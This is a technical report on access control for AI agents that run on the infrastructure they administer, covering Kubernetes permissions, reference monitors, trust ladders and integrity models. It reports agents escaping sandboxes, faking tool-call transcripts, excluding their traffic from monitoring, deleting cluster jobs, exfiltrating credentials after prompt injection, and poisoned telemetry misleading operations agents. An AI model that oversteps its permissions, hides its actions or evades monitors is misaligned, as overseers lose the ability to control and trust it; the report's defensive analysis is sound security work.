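# Trust levels and privilege limits for AI agents that operate the infrastructure they run on

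## Background: agents, infrastructure and access control

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions on a computer system. Most agents run as ordinary jobs on the system, where they edit files, run programs and return results. Others administer the system by starting and stopping programs, moving work between machines, installing updates and changing settings. An agent that administers the system it runs on can control the components that confine it, record its actions, supply it with computing resources and restart it after a failure. Trust levels and privilege limits are ways to decide how much of that control an agent gets and to enforce that decision.

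The rest of this report uses one example. A company keeps its web shop and its internal programs on a cluster, which is a group of machines that software manages as a unit. Two agents work there. The coding agent fixes bugs and writes features. The operations agent looks after the cluster by reacting to alarms, adding capacity and replacing faulty machines. The program that drives the operations agent itself runs on one of the cluster's machines.

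### From model output to tool call

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself, it cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). The program around the model, called the harness, supplies those abilities through tools, which are named operations with a fixed argument format, such as reading a file or running a command. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

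The word "harness" has no settled definition. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds recurring features in the literature but no single definition, and uses the word for everything the model needs but does not itself supply. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four things, all present while the agent is working: a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters the model's limited input, and controls such as limits and checks. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the word only for the loop, which it separates from the session (the log of everything that happened) and the sandbox. Here, "harness" means the program that runs the loop, passes on tool calls and keeps state. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. The harness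 and the sandbox may run in the same container or separately.

Suppose the web shop becomes slow and a monitoring program sends an alert to the operations agent's harness. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant notes from earlier sessions and the alert itself. The model outputs a structured request. In the format documented in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request has an identifier, a tool name and an input. Here the tool runs commands, and the input is one that raises the number of copies of the shop from three to five.

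Nothing in the cluster has changed yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own; other code has to carry out the request. Technical controls on an agent can therefore be placed between the model's output and the resulting action. The harness parses the request, checks it against its own rules (many harnesses wait for a person to approve certain commands) and runs the tool. It then adds the tool's output to the list of messages, matched to the request by its identifier, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

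A rule in the prompt constrains an agent less strictly than a rule in the harness's code. Pirch and colleagues describe the instruction files of the agents they examined as suggestions, because only the model prevents a violation and later text in the prompt can override the rules. The instruction "never delete a database" makes a deletion less likely but does not remove the agent's ability to delete one.

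### The layers beneath the agent

The command runs on a stack of layers, with the hardware at the bottom. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains how hardware can keep programs apart. A special register in the processor holds the start and length of the memory area that the running program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against it. A program that could load any value into this register could reach memory outside its area, so the hardware allows the register to be loaded only when the privileged state bit is on. Only the supervisor program runs with this bit on. An ordinary program can turn it on only through an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to the supervisor at a planned entry point.

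The supervisor is now called the kernel, the core of an operating system, and a program's request to it is called a system call. Programs use system calls to open files, start other programs and send data over a network.

A hypervisor sits below the kernel and shares one physical machine among several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described this arrangement as "an operating system for running an operating system". A container is a lighter alternative, a group of processes to which the kernel shows only certain files, other processes and network connections. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so the boundary between them can be no stronger than that kernel.

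An orchestrator runs containers across many machines, and Kubernetes is a widely used one. Its machines are called nodes, and its smallest unit of work is a pod, which is one or more containers that run together. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a cluster as a set of worker nodes, which run the pods, and a control plane, which manages the nodes and pods. The control plane includes an API server, which receives requests, and etcd, which stores all the cluster's data. It also has a scheduler, which picks a node for each new pod, and controllers, which compare the cluster's recorded state with its actual state and act on any difference. A program called the kubelet runs on every node and keeps the containers assigned to that node running.

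The command in the tool call sends the API server a request to set the number of copies to five. The server checks the request and writes the new number to etcd. A controller finds three pods where there should be five and creates records for two more. The scheduler assigns each new pod to a node, where the kubelet has the containers started and the kernel gives them memory and processor time. But the API server responds as soon as it has stored the new number, so the text returned to the model confirms only that the number was stored, not that the two new copies are running. If no node has room, the new pods wait, and the agent will find out only if it checks again.

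In this report, "control plane" means the services that decide what runs where and with which permissions, and "workloads" means the jobs those services manage. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* calls the harness the "control plane" because it handles approvals, records and recovery for the model. The two uses are easy to confuse when an agent operates the infrastructure it runs on, because its harness may be a control plane in OpenAI's sense and also run as an ordinary pod in the cluster.

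The division also depends on configuration. Setup scripts usually keep users' containers off the machine that hosts the control plane, but small clusters often run both on the same machine. The Kubernetes documentation also lists a "self-hosted" variant, in which the control plane runs as pods inside the cluster it manages. The company in the example has dedicated nodes for its control plane, and the operations agent's harness runs as a pod on a worker node.

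### Identity, credential and permission

An identity is the name a system uses for whoever or whatever makes a request. Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of an identity a "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability. Logged actions can be separated only by identity, so if both agents used one account, the cluster's log would not show which of them had acted. A credential is what the requester presents to prove its identity, such as a password, key or token. A permission allows a particular kind of access to a particular object, such as reading a file but not writing it. Privilege is the sum of an identity's permissions, meaning everything it is technically able to do, whether or not it should.

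Programs in a Kubernetes cluster get their identities from service accounts. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, each account belongs to a namespace, a named section of the cluster, and a pod receives a short-lived token for the account named in its specification. In the first step of access control, authentication, the API server checks the token's signature and expiry date and whether the pod that holds it still exists, so deleting the pod invalidates the token.

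The server then checks authorization by looking for a policy that allows this identity to perform this action on this object. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, Bob may read pods in one namespace, but the server refuses his requests to write there or to read in any other namespace. Requests that would change something then pass through admission control, a set of modules that can inspect the proposed object and alter or reject it. A request needs approval from only one authorization module, but any admission module can reject it. Kubernetes can also keep an audit log of actions by users, programs and the control plane.

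These access controls don't check the reason for a request. The API server receives a valid token and a permitted action from the operations agent's account. The request looks the same whether the model produced it because the shop was slow or because a stranger had planted an instruction in a log file that the agent read (a prompt injection).

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should have only the privileges that its job requires. They argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, access is absent until someone grants it. For instance, a default service account in Kubernetes starts with almost no permissions. Their principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every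 object, explicitly including access during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Administrators tend to bypass the checks during these activities, which also make up most of an operations agent's work.

In the example, the company has given its agents these permissions:

| Object | Coding agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files and commands in its own container | read, write, run | read, write, run |
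| Source code | read; write to branches that a person must merge | read |
| Pods | read, in the development namespace | read, create, change and delete, in every namespace |
| Nodes | none | add, update, restart and remove |
| Network rules and resource limits | none | read and change |
| Log collection | none | read logs; change the collector's settings |
| Roles (the rules on who may do what) | none | read |

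A table like this one understates what the operations agent can do. Saltzer and Schroeder consider how to determine whether a certain O'Hara could in any way get access to a file. This requires checking not only O'Hara's permission for the file, but also whether he can change that permission, whether he can change who may change it, and so on. The operations agent cannot edit roles, but it can create a pod in any namespace, and Kubernetes gives a new pod the token of whichever service account the specification names. Unless something else prevents it, the agent can start a pod under a more powerful account and act through that pod. "Every namespace" also includes the one that holds the agent's own harness, and the nodes it may restart include the one the harness runs on.

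A workload agent is one whose permitted actions cannot change anything that confines, records, supplies or restarts it. Given the actions in its column, the coding agent is a workload agent as long as the person who merges its code reads it first. An operator agent is one whose task is to administer infrastructure. The operations agent is an operator agent that administers the infrastructure it runs on.

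### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Anderson's report came out of a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study's panel was concerned about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs. Controlling who could get into the system would not stop such a user. An agent with a shell also has legitimate access and can write and run programs, whether or not it is malicious.

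The panel's answer was the concept of a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorized references. The authorizations form a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program that acts), a column for each object and the allowed operations in the cells. A mechanism that implements the concept must always be invoked, be tamper-proof and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

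The panel thought the need for tamper-proofing was obvious. On the first requirement, it added that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. The panel wanted the mechanism to be small enough for people to examine in full, because it saw no other grounds for confidence and had a low opinion of testing by attack. Teams of hired attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, but even a failed attack would have left the system's security unknown.

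GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer, was the counter-example. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program called on the supervisor for input and output. The supervisor mostly ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor is counted as part of the checking mechanism, the mechanism was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and mainstream kernels today are far larger.

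An agent's harness falls well short of the same standard if its own permission rules are the only control. The harness checks a command before it runs, but not each file that the command then opens, so its check is not always invoked. Pirch and colleagues found that all four of the agents they tested enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, which is poor protection against tampering. Harnesses also change constantly, which makes them hard to analyze completely. For example, Anthropic had added a workaround to one harness for a habit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then found it unnecessary with the next model it tried, Claude Opus 4.5. A harness's checks catch many mistakes, but a limit that has to hold must be enforced by a layer that the agent's commands cannot alter.

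The trusted computing base is everything that such a limit depends on. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the protection mechanisms of a computer system, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. In practice, one starts from a particular guarantee and asks which components must work correctly for it to hold. For example, the guarantee that the coding agent cannot read the company's payroll data, which sits in another namespace, depends on the hardware, the nodes' kernels, the container software, the API server and etcd. The coding agent's model and harness are outside the trusted computing base for this guarantee, because no failure in either can expose the payroll data.

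The guarantee depends on the operations agent, which can change network rules, replace nodes and start pods in the payroll namespace. It holds only if the agent does not misuse these powers. By Anderson's rule, this makes the agent, its model and its prompt part of the security apparatus. They would have to be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis, but no one knows how to establish either property for a large language model.

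## Running a workload and managing the infrastructure beneath it

The coding agent and the operations agent run on the same cluster, in the same kind of container, and perhaps with the same model. They differ in how much their permitted actions can affect. Two sets define this difference precisely. This is a working definition, not an industry standard.

An agent is a workload agent if its permitted actions cannot change, directly or through other components, anything that enforces limits on it, records what it does, supplies it with resources or restarts it. If its permitted actions can change any of these things, the agent administers at least part of its own confinement.

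For the operations agent, E includes its container, the kernel of its node, the network rules for its pod, the API server with its roles and admission modules, the log collector, and the controller that replaces its pod after a crash. E also includes the service that runs the model, which may belong to another company.

R is harder to list because it includes objects the agent can change through other components. One starts with the objects that the agent's permissions let it change, then keeps adding whatever the listed objects can change until there is nothing new to add. For example, R includes roles if the operations agent can start a pod under an account that may edit roles.

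One can also search backward from E, asking what can change each member, what can change that, and so on, until the chain reaches one of the agent's permissions or runs out. Both searches give the same answer because they follow the same chains. The backward search is often more practical because E is usually the shorter list, and tracing it reveals objects that few people think of as security controls, such as the image registry, from which nodes download container software.

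An agent makes a "change" here when it raises its memory allowance or deletes a log entry, but not when it uses up the allowance or runs commands that produce ordinary log entries. A chain ends at a check that can block the change and that the agent cannot alter, such as a person's review of code before it is merged.

The test counts only permitted actions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their sandbox through a vulnerable package proxy, a server that fetches software packages for isolated programs. Nobody had permitted that, so the escape route lay outside R. The label "workload agent" describes only the access people meant to give an agent, which can still break out of a badly built sandbox.

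An agent can also have great power over someone else's infrastructure. Suppose a contractor's agent runs on the contractor's own machines and holds credentials to remove nodes and delete databases on the company's cluster. It could shut down the web shop within minutes. Its task makes it an operator agent, but because R and E share nothing, it is also a workload agent on the machines where it runs. Its blast radius (the most damage it could do with its access) is large, but the contractor can still stop it, and the agent cannot tamper with the contractor's record of its actions. Conversely, an agent that manages only the test machine it runs on can do little damage, but it may be able to remove every limit placed on it.

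### Four kinds of overlap

E covers policy, records, resources and lifecycle, and an agent's reach can extend to any of these without the others.

Suppose the shop cannot connect to a new payment provider because a cluster-wide network rule blocks outgoing connections. The operations agent deletes the rule, and payments go through. But the rule also covered the agent's own harness, so its commands can now send data to any address on the internet. The agent may not notice this overlap in policy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from five countries co-wrote, recommends prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. A check limited to edits to the agent's own role would miss the deleted network rule, which doesn't mention the agent.

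An agent that manages the logs of its own actions can also hide those actions by accident. Suppose an alarm reports that log files are filling a disk, and the operations agent sets the log collector to drop routine entries from the namespace that produces the most. If the agent's own harness runs in that namespace, its tool calls disappear from the log. In the agencies' example, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has broad write access to the file system. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs.

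Protecting the log store isn't enough if the agent can influence what reaches it. During the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, some agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the transcripts showed commands and outputs that did not match what the agents had done. Charnock and colleagues report that investigators found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The investigators also estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing because containers had been reset or ended early. An agent with permission to restart containers may therefore be able to erase records without accessing the logs.

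Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A tester from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found it relatively simple to change an environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) so that traffic no longer registered as coming from Claude Code. Any agent that can set this variable for its own session has an overlap in records, because it can exclude its own traffic from monitoring, even though nobody would call it an administrator.

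Resources are the most routine case. Suppose the operations agent's harness keeps running out of memory and the kernel kills it. If the agent doubles the memory limit for that pod, as it would for any other, it has raised its own memory limit. It could also add nodes and start more copies of itself on them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that this coding model helped the team during its launch by scaling GPU clusters as traffic rose and fell. If those clusters served the model to its users, as the context suggests, the model was helping to adjust its own computing resources.

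To install a kernel update on every node, the operations agent has to move the pods off each node before restarting it. Eventually it reaches the node that runs its own harness, and the harness stops partway through the job. A controller starts a new harness elsewhere, which has to use saved notes or the state of the cluster to work out how far the update got. The agent could avoid the interruption by skipping that node, but then the kernel that confines it would stay unpatched. The six agencies describe a similar shortcut, in which an agent told to maximize uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots.

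This overlap in lifecycle also makes the agent harder to stop. Someone would stop it by setting the number of copies of its harness to zero, but the agent has permission to change that number back.

### Cases that are hard to classify

If a coding agent can edit its own settings file, whether R and E overlap depends on what reads the file and when. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a weakness in how Claude Code handled such a file. Settings in a project folder could define a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically. Claude Code read these settings at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so a hook in a stranger's project could run without the user's consent. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait to read the file until the user accepts the folder. That keeps out strangers' hooks, but it does not address an agent that writes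 to the file in a folder the user already trusts. If the file can loosen permission rules or start commands outside the sandbox, R and E overlap, and the agent's edits take effect at the next start.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a framework for long-running agents, in which an agent can rewrite all the files that configure it, including its own operating instructions. These files guide the model but don't enforce anything, so rewriting them changes no member of E. Rewriting them can still do harm, because the agent will read any instruction an attacker plants there again in every later session. The virtual machine around an OpenClaw agent confines it, so the agent administers its own confinement only if it can change that machine from within, for example with credentials for the cloud account that owns it.

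An agent can even rewrite its harness and remain a workload agent. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness around a fixed core, which the paper calls a kernel, though it is not an operating-system kernel. The core runs each agent in a fresh container with the network off by default. It keeps its own code, the scoring programs and the credentials out of that container, and rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its files. Once an agent has used up its budget, the core cuts it off at the next model call. The developers saw no attempt to escape, but two of the scoring programs remained exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. Keeping a check out of R protects it from edits but does not correct flaws in the check itself.

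A build pipeline, the series of automatic steps that turns source code into running software, can create an overlap between running a workload and managing its infrastructure, but the effect is delayed until the next deployment. If the coding agent can change the pipeline that deploys it, it can choose the permission rules, sandbox settings and service account with which its next version starts. An audit of its current permissions in the cluster would not reveal this. In the example, a person must merge the coding agent's changes, which prevents this if that person reads them and the pipeline ignores unmerged branches. Some pipelines, however, run tests from unmerged branches with the pipeline's own credentials.

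Reading every change is also difficult in practice. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but the company also reports that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Agents already write harness code. OpenAI says its engineers used Codex, its coding agent, to optimize and adapt the harness for GPT‑5.3‑Codex.

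An agent that can send requests directly to its host's container software can usually start a container that includes the host's whole file system and runs with administrator rights. Through that container it can rewrite the host's settings, read other containers' credentials and stop the log collector, so almost everything in E on that machine is then in R. An agent that runs containers inside its own sandbox, without access to the host's container software, can do much less because the inner containers inherit the sandbox's limits. "May start containers" is therefore too vague an entry for a permission table.

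Finally, the company could move the operations agent's harness to a second cluster used only to manage the first. The agent keeps its permissions on the shop's cluster and has none on the management cluster, so it can no longer directly reach its own container, kernel, log collector or restart controller. The test still has to cover whatever the clusters share. If both download software from one image registry and the agent can write to it, the agent can replace the software that confines it. A backup program on the shop's cluster may also hold a credential for the management cluster, which the agent could use by starting a pod under that program's account. Without such links, R and E share nothing, and the operations agent becomes a workload agent with a large blast radius, like the contractor's.

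### Why the overlap matters

The argument's premises are that a limit binds a party only if that party cannot change it, and that administering infrastructure includes changing limits. Therefore, the only limits that bind an agent on the infrastructure it administers are those that someone has kept out of its remit. These are the members of E that are not in R.

The premise about binding restates Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. Most of the time, an agent will probably respect a limit that it could remove, but people set limits mainly for the occasions when the agent is mistaken or following an attacker's instructions, and its restraint is least reliable then. Anthropic uses training and instructions to encourage this restraint, but describes them as shaping what an agent tends to do, not what it is capable of. It has also seen its models "helpfully" escape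 a sandbox to finish a task. *Infinity Machine* likewise concludes that agents that edit their own harness need containment that "does not rely on the model's cooperation".

Even a limit that the agent can change can bind it for a while. If raising a quota takes an hour and alerts a person who can cancel the change, the quota holds for that hour. A limit that the agent can change only slowly and visibly is therefore more useful than one it can change silently.

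The premise that administration includes changing limits is the weaker of the two, because it is true of the job as a whole but not of every task. Restarting a crashed copy of the shop changes no limit, but planning capacity means setting quotas, connecting services means editing network rules, and updating a node replaces the kernel that keeps its containers apart. Designers have the most room to act on this premise, since a company can take these tasks away from the agent or narrow them, for example by letting it edit the network rules of every namespace except its own. Each exception removes part of the overlap, but someone else then has to do the excluded work.

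Companies already accept that a human administrator with full rights over a server can delete its logs and raise her own quota, but much of what limits her doesn't run on the server. Her employer can dismiss her, colleagues may notice what she does, and courts can punish her, and her rights over the server give her no power over any of them. An agent's limits are nearly all software, much of it on the infrastructure the agent operates. There are exceptions, such as an outside company that runs the model and can cut off access, which helps once somebody has noticed a problem but doesn't restore a missing log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that governance mechanisms for people do not always carry over to agents, though they recommend separation of duties for agents as well.

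Anthropic itself makes the comparison with people. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. It included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic, a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, and the only reliable defense was to block outgoing traffic and restrict file access so that the credentials were out of reach. This supports the objection as far as behavior goes. But the operations agent can change network rules, so it could switch off the defense that would have worked in this exercise.

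Running the operations agent on a separate management cluster can remove the overlap for that agent, as long as the cluster it manages has no control over the management cluster. But the management cluster also needs updates, quotas and repairs. If a second agent runs on it and handles these, the same overlap exists one level down, and adding a third cluster would only move it again. At some level, the infrastructure has to be managed by people or be so small and stable that it rarely needs administration.

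*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an example of this separation in OpenShell, a program for running agents from the chip maker NVIDIA. Each agent runs in a sandbox without network access of its own, and a supervisor process outside the sandbox handles every connection. If the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent. Another component manages the sandboxes' lifecycle, delivers policy and credentials to the supervisor and receives its logs. A companion hardware design inspects the agent's requests from a separate processor, in a trust domain apart from the host, and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave its software boundary. The design keeps policy, records and lifecycle management outside the agent's sandbox, but the paper gives no results from attacks on it. An agent assigned to update OpenShell or its host machines would again be managing the infrastructure it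 runs on.

### How much access agents already have

In 2025, agents that manage infrastructure were still mostly a research proposal. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, argued for agents that assist the engineers who run a company's cloud systems. They built four prototypes on models from the GPT-4 family and gave them tasks on virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The prototypes differed in how they reached the cloud: through a Python library, a command line, the web portal or infrastructure as code, which means files that describe the desired state and leave the steps to a tool. These were their success rates:

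| Interface | Creating machines | Updating machines | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Command line | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Infrastructure as code | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| Web portal | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The percentages are rough because there were only three creation tasks, three update tasks and five monitoring tasks, and the models are now old. The failures are more informative. One update required the agent to save a machine's image, destroy the machine and build a new one from the image. The three prototypes that had to carry out these steps themselves had trouble saving the image, while the infrastructure-as-code tool replaced the machine automatically.

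Yang and colleagues therefore proposed that an agent try a change in a test environment, then write its plan as a program that other software can check against the company's policies. They also wanted different access privileges for different agents, audit trails, ways to roll back failed changes, and the ordinary human interfaces as a fallback. Their proposal does not address where the agent runs. If it runs on the infrastructure it manages, it may be able to change the audit trail and the fallback.

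Tests of such agents remain small. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each task. They plan to expand the set to 40 to 60 tasks.

AI developers have begun using models for this work without waiting for larger tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that its Codex team had used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which permissions the model held or which steps a person had to approve, so readers can't tell from it how much control the model had.

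In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now "routine". It argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while each new capability and permission increases the damage a failure could do. It also argues that as agents take on work that once needed a whole team, organizations give up more by not using them, and the engineering problem becomes how to cap the damage.

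Anthropic's statement is about blast radius and does not by itself show an overlap, because an agent could take down an internal service that has nothing to do with its own confinement. Charnock and colleagues come closer to the question of overlap when they list what agents inside AI companies may be able to reach: model weights (the files that make up a trained model), the systems that test models for safety, production code, and the ability to launch training runs. They also note that only some of Anthropic's internal agents run in a sandbox, while OpenAI requires isolation for jobs that execute model-written code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small deployments of their own without human knowledge, but could not have made them highly robust.

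Broad access has already led to accidents. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an unmonitored sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive Anthropic cluster. Anthropic has since tightened some controls. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company has reduced standing access to systems with model weights and customer data, and that its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

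Other sources give agents much less privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the operations agent entirely. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an intermediate approach for agents that run scientific computing jobs. These agents may read freely and edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories, but a person has to approve every job they submit. The developers would let an agent resubmit a repaired job unattended only after seeing evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction.

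## What a trust level means and what can justify one

People usually describe decisions about an agent's access in terms of trust, a word that covers four separate things. Trustworthiness is how the agent will behave, including when it makes a mistake or reads an attacker's text. Trust in the narrow sense is reliance, meaning that someone trusts an agent if something they need would fail when the agent misbehaves. "Trusted" in "trusted computing base" has only this meaning. Privilege is what the agent is technically able to do, and autonomy is what it does without asking a person first.

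Each pair of these can come apart:

| Pair | A case where they differ |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and trust | The payroll department depends on the operations agent, which can start pods in its namespace, although nobody has checked how the agent behaves there. |
| Trustworthiness and privilege | A careful agent has an account with no permissions, while a careless one has full rights. |
| Trustworthiness and autonomy | The operations agent handles night alarms alone because the engineers are asleep. |
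| Trust and privilege | Engineers act on the diagnoses of an agent that can only read. A wrong diagnosis could lead them to delete the wrong database. |
| Trust and autonomy | An agent asks before every command, but the person who approves relies on the agent's own explanation of it. |
| Privilege and autonomy | The operations agent can remove any node but must wait for approval. The coding agent edits files in its container all day without asking. |

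A trust level is an assigned class that sets the maximum privilege an agent may receive. Whoever assigns it is guessing how trustworthy the agent is, and the resulting privilege determines who will have to rely on the agent. The agent's autonomy needs to be set separately from its trust level.

### Ladders and partial orders

Scarab Project's *Trust Levels* describes a runtime for agents with four strictly ordered levels: untrusted, sandboxed, trusted and privileged. Each agent has a manifest, a file that lists the capabilities it needs. An untrusted agent has none by default. A sandboxed agent, the standard kind, can read and write files in declared folders. A trusted agent can also use a wider range of folders, the local network and stored secrets, and can start child agents. A privileged agent has full access "within the agent world". The level also determines the limits that the kernel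 enforces, such as which system calls the agent may make. When an agent starts, Scarab rejects its manifest if it lists capabilities beyond those the level allows. Later grants can temporarily add capabilities, but only ones the level allows.

These names mix the four notions, since "trusted" here means an amount of privilege. Scarab also confines agents at every level, including the two above "sandboxed". Even a privileged agent cannot write to the directories that hold the system's own programs. This limit is sensible for most agents, but the operations agent must write to those directories to install updates on a node, so no Scarab level covers that part of its job.

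A strict ladder also cannot rank the two agents in the example. The coding agent may write source code but not access nodes, while the operations agent may replace nodes but only read source code. If the operations agent ranks higher, its ceiling includes everything the coding agent may receive. Someone could then give it write access to the source code, which would let a single agent write a program and put it on every node. If the coding agent ranks higher, it becomes eligible for control of the nodes. If they share a level, each is eligible for the other's permissions. The manifests could leave these permissions out, but then the separation between the agents would depend on the manifests, not on their trust levels.

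A partial order avoids this because it allows levels to be incomparable. For example, a level can consist of a grade *g* and a set of areas *C*, with the rule that (*g*₁, *C*₁) ≤ (*g*₂, *C*₂) only if *g*₁ ≤ *g*₂ and *C*₁ is a subset of *C*₂. The coding agent might have (2, {source}) and the operations agent (2, {cluster}), so neither ranks above the other. The lowest level that covers both is (2, {source, cluster}). The deployment pipeline takes in source code and changes the cluster, so it needs that level and should be guarded with particular care.

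Partial orders are harder to manage than ladders. With just four areas, there are sixteen possible sets for each grade, and an agent can be promoted in more than one direction. A ladder is good enough for a single quantity, such as how strongly a sandbox isolates an agent, and a company can use one for that while granting permissions as sets.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, a design for an operating system for agents, compute permissions as an intersection of sets:

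*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

The developer declares the most an agent could need, the operator grants some or all of that, and the system removes whatever the current situation rules out. Suppose the developer declares adding and removing nodes, the operator grants both, and the company forbids removals during its busiest sales week. The agent can then only add nodes that week. Because an action must be allowed at all three steps, an overly generous permission at one step cannot allow what another rules out.

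### Protection rings and integrity levels

Processors also have levels of privilege, called protection rings, which the Multics operating system introduced in the 1960s. The rings are nested, with the kernel in the innermost one, and code in one ring can use everything that the rings outside it can use. Mainstream systems now use mainly two rings, the supervisor arrangement that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

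Rings protect the kernel from programs, but not the reverse. A program's ring also doesn't depend on what the program has read, which matters a great deal for an agent because anything it reads can change what it does next.

Ken Biba's integrity model of 1977 does take reading into account. Every subject *s* (an active program) and every object *o* (such as a file) has an integrity level, written *i*(*s*) and *i*(*o*). High integrity means that only reliable sources have influenced the thing in question. Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, lists Biba's three policies and notes that only strict integrity had much lasting influence. All three forbid a subject to write to an object above its own level. They differ on reading, and the last column applies them to an operations agent that investigates a fault in the web shop:

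| Policy | Rule for reading | Effect on the operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Allowed only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*) | It cannot read the shop's logs. |
| Low-water mark | Always allowed, but *i*(*s*) then falls to the lower of *i*(*s*) and *i*(*o*) | It reads the logs and can then no longer change the cluster. |
| Ring | Always allowed, with no change of level | It reads the logs and repairs the cluster, but an outsider's text can influence the repair. |

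The low-water-mark rule prevents low-integrity data from reaching an object with a higher integrity level. Suppose a program *s* reads object *o*₁ and then writes to object *o*₂. After the read, the program's integrity level satisfies *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*₁). The write requires *i*(*o*₂) ≤ *i*(*s*), so *i*(*o*₂) ≤ *i*(*o*₁). The same reasoning applies at each step in a chain of programs and files, so the last object can never have a higher level than the first.

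Suppose the company's cluster settings have trust level 3, its source code has level 2, and any text an outsider can influence has level 1. An alarm starts the operations agent at level 3. The agent reads the list of nodes, which is also level 3, and stays at that level. Then it opens the shop's log, which contains search terms that visitors typed, and drops to level 1. The log shows that the shop needs more memory, but the memory limit is a level-3 setting that the agent is no longer allowed to change. The agent's notes are now level 1 too, so any new session that reads them also drops to level 1.

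Researchers at Stony Brook University call this self-revocation and point out that it makes applications fail in ways their developers did not plan for. According to Debian's *MAC_LOMAC(4)*, the manual page for a FreeBSD module that applies the rule, a demotion may also revoke shared memory that the program already has open.

One log entry lowers the trust level of the whole session because today's agents do not keep their inputs apart. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context. An operations agent with a fixed account and unrestricted access to logs in effect works under Biba's ring policy, so its safety depends on how well the model resists misleading text.

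### How manipulated telemetry misleads operations agents

Telemetry means logs, measurements and traces of requests as they pass through a system. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as an observation channel that an adversary can write to. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues measured how much this matters in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), which they call the first security analysis of AI agents for IT operations.

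The experiment used three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking system), each with an agent that could read telemetry, run shell commands and propose repairs. The simulated attacker had no privileged account, did not know the system's internals and could use only the application's public interface. It tried to get the agent to choose a "repair" that would weaken the system's security. The three applications were tested with two agent designs, two models and three kinds of harmful repair. This gave 36 combinations, each run five times, for a total of 180 trials.

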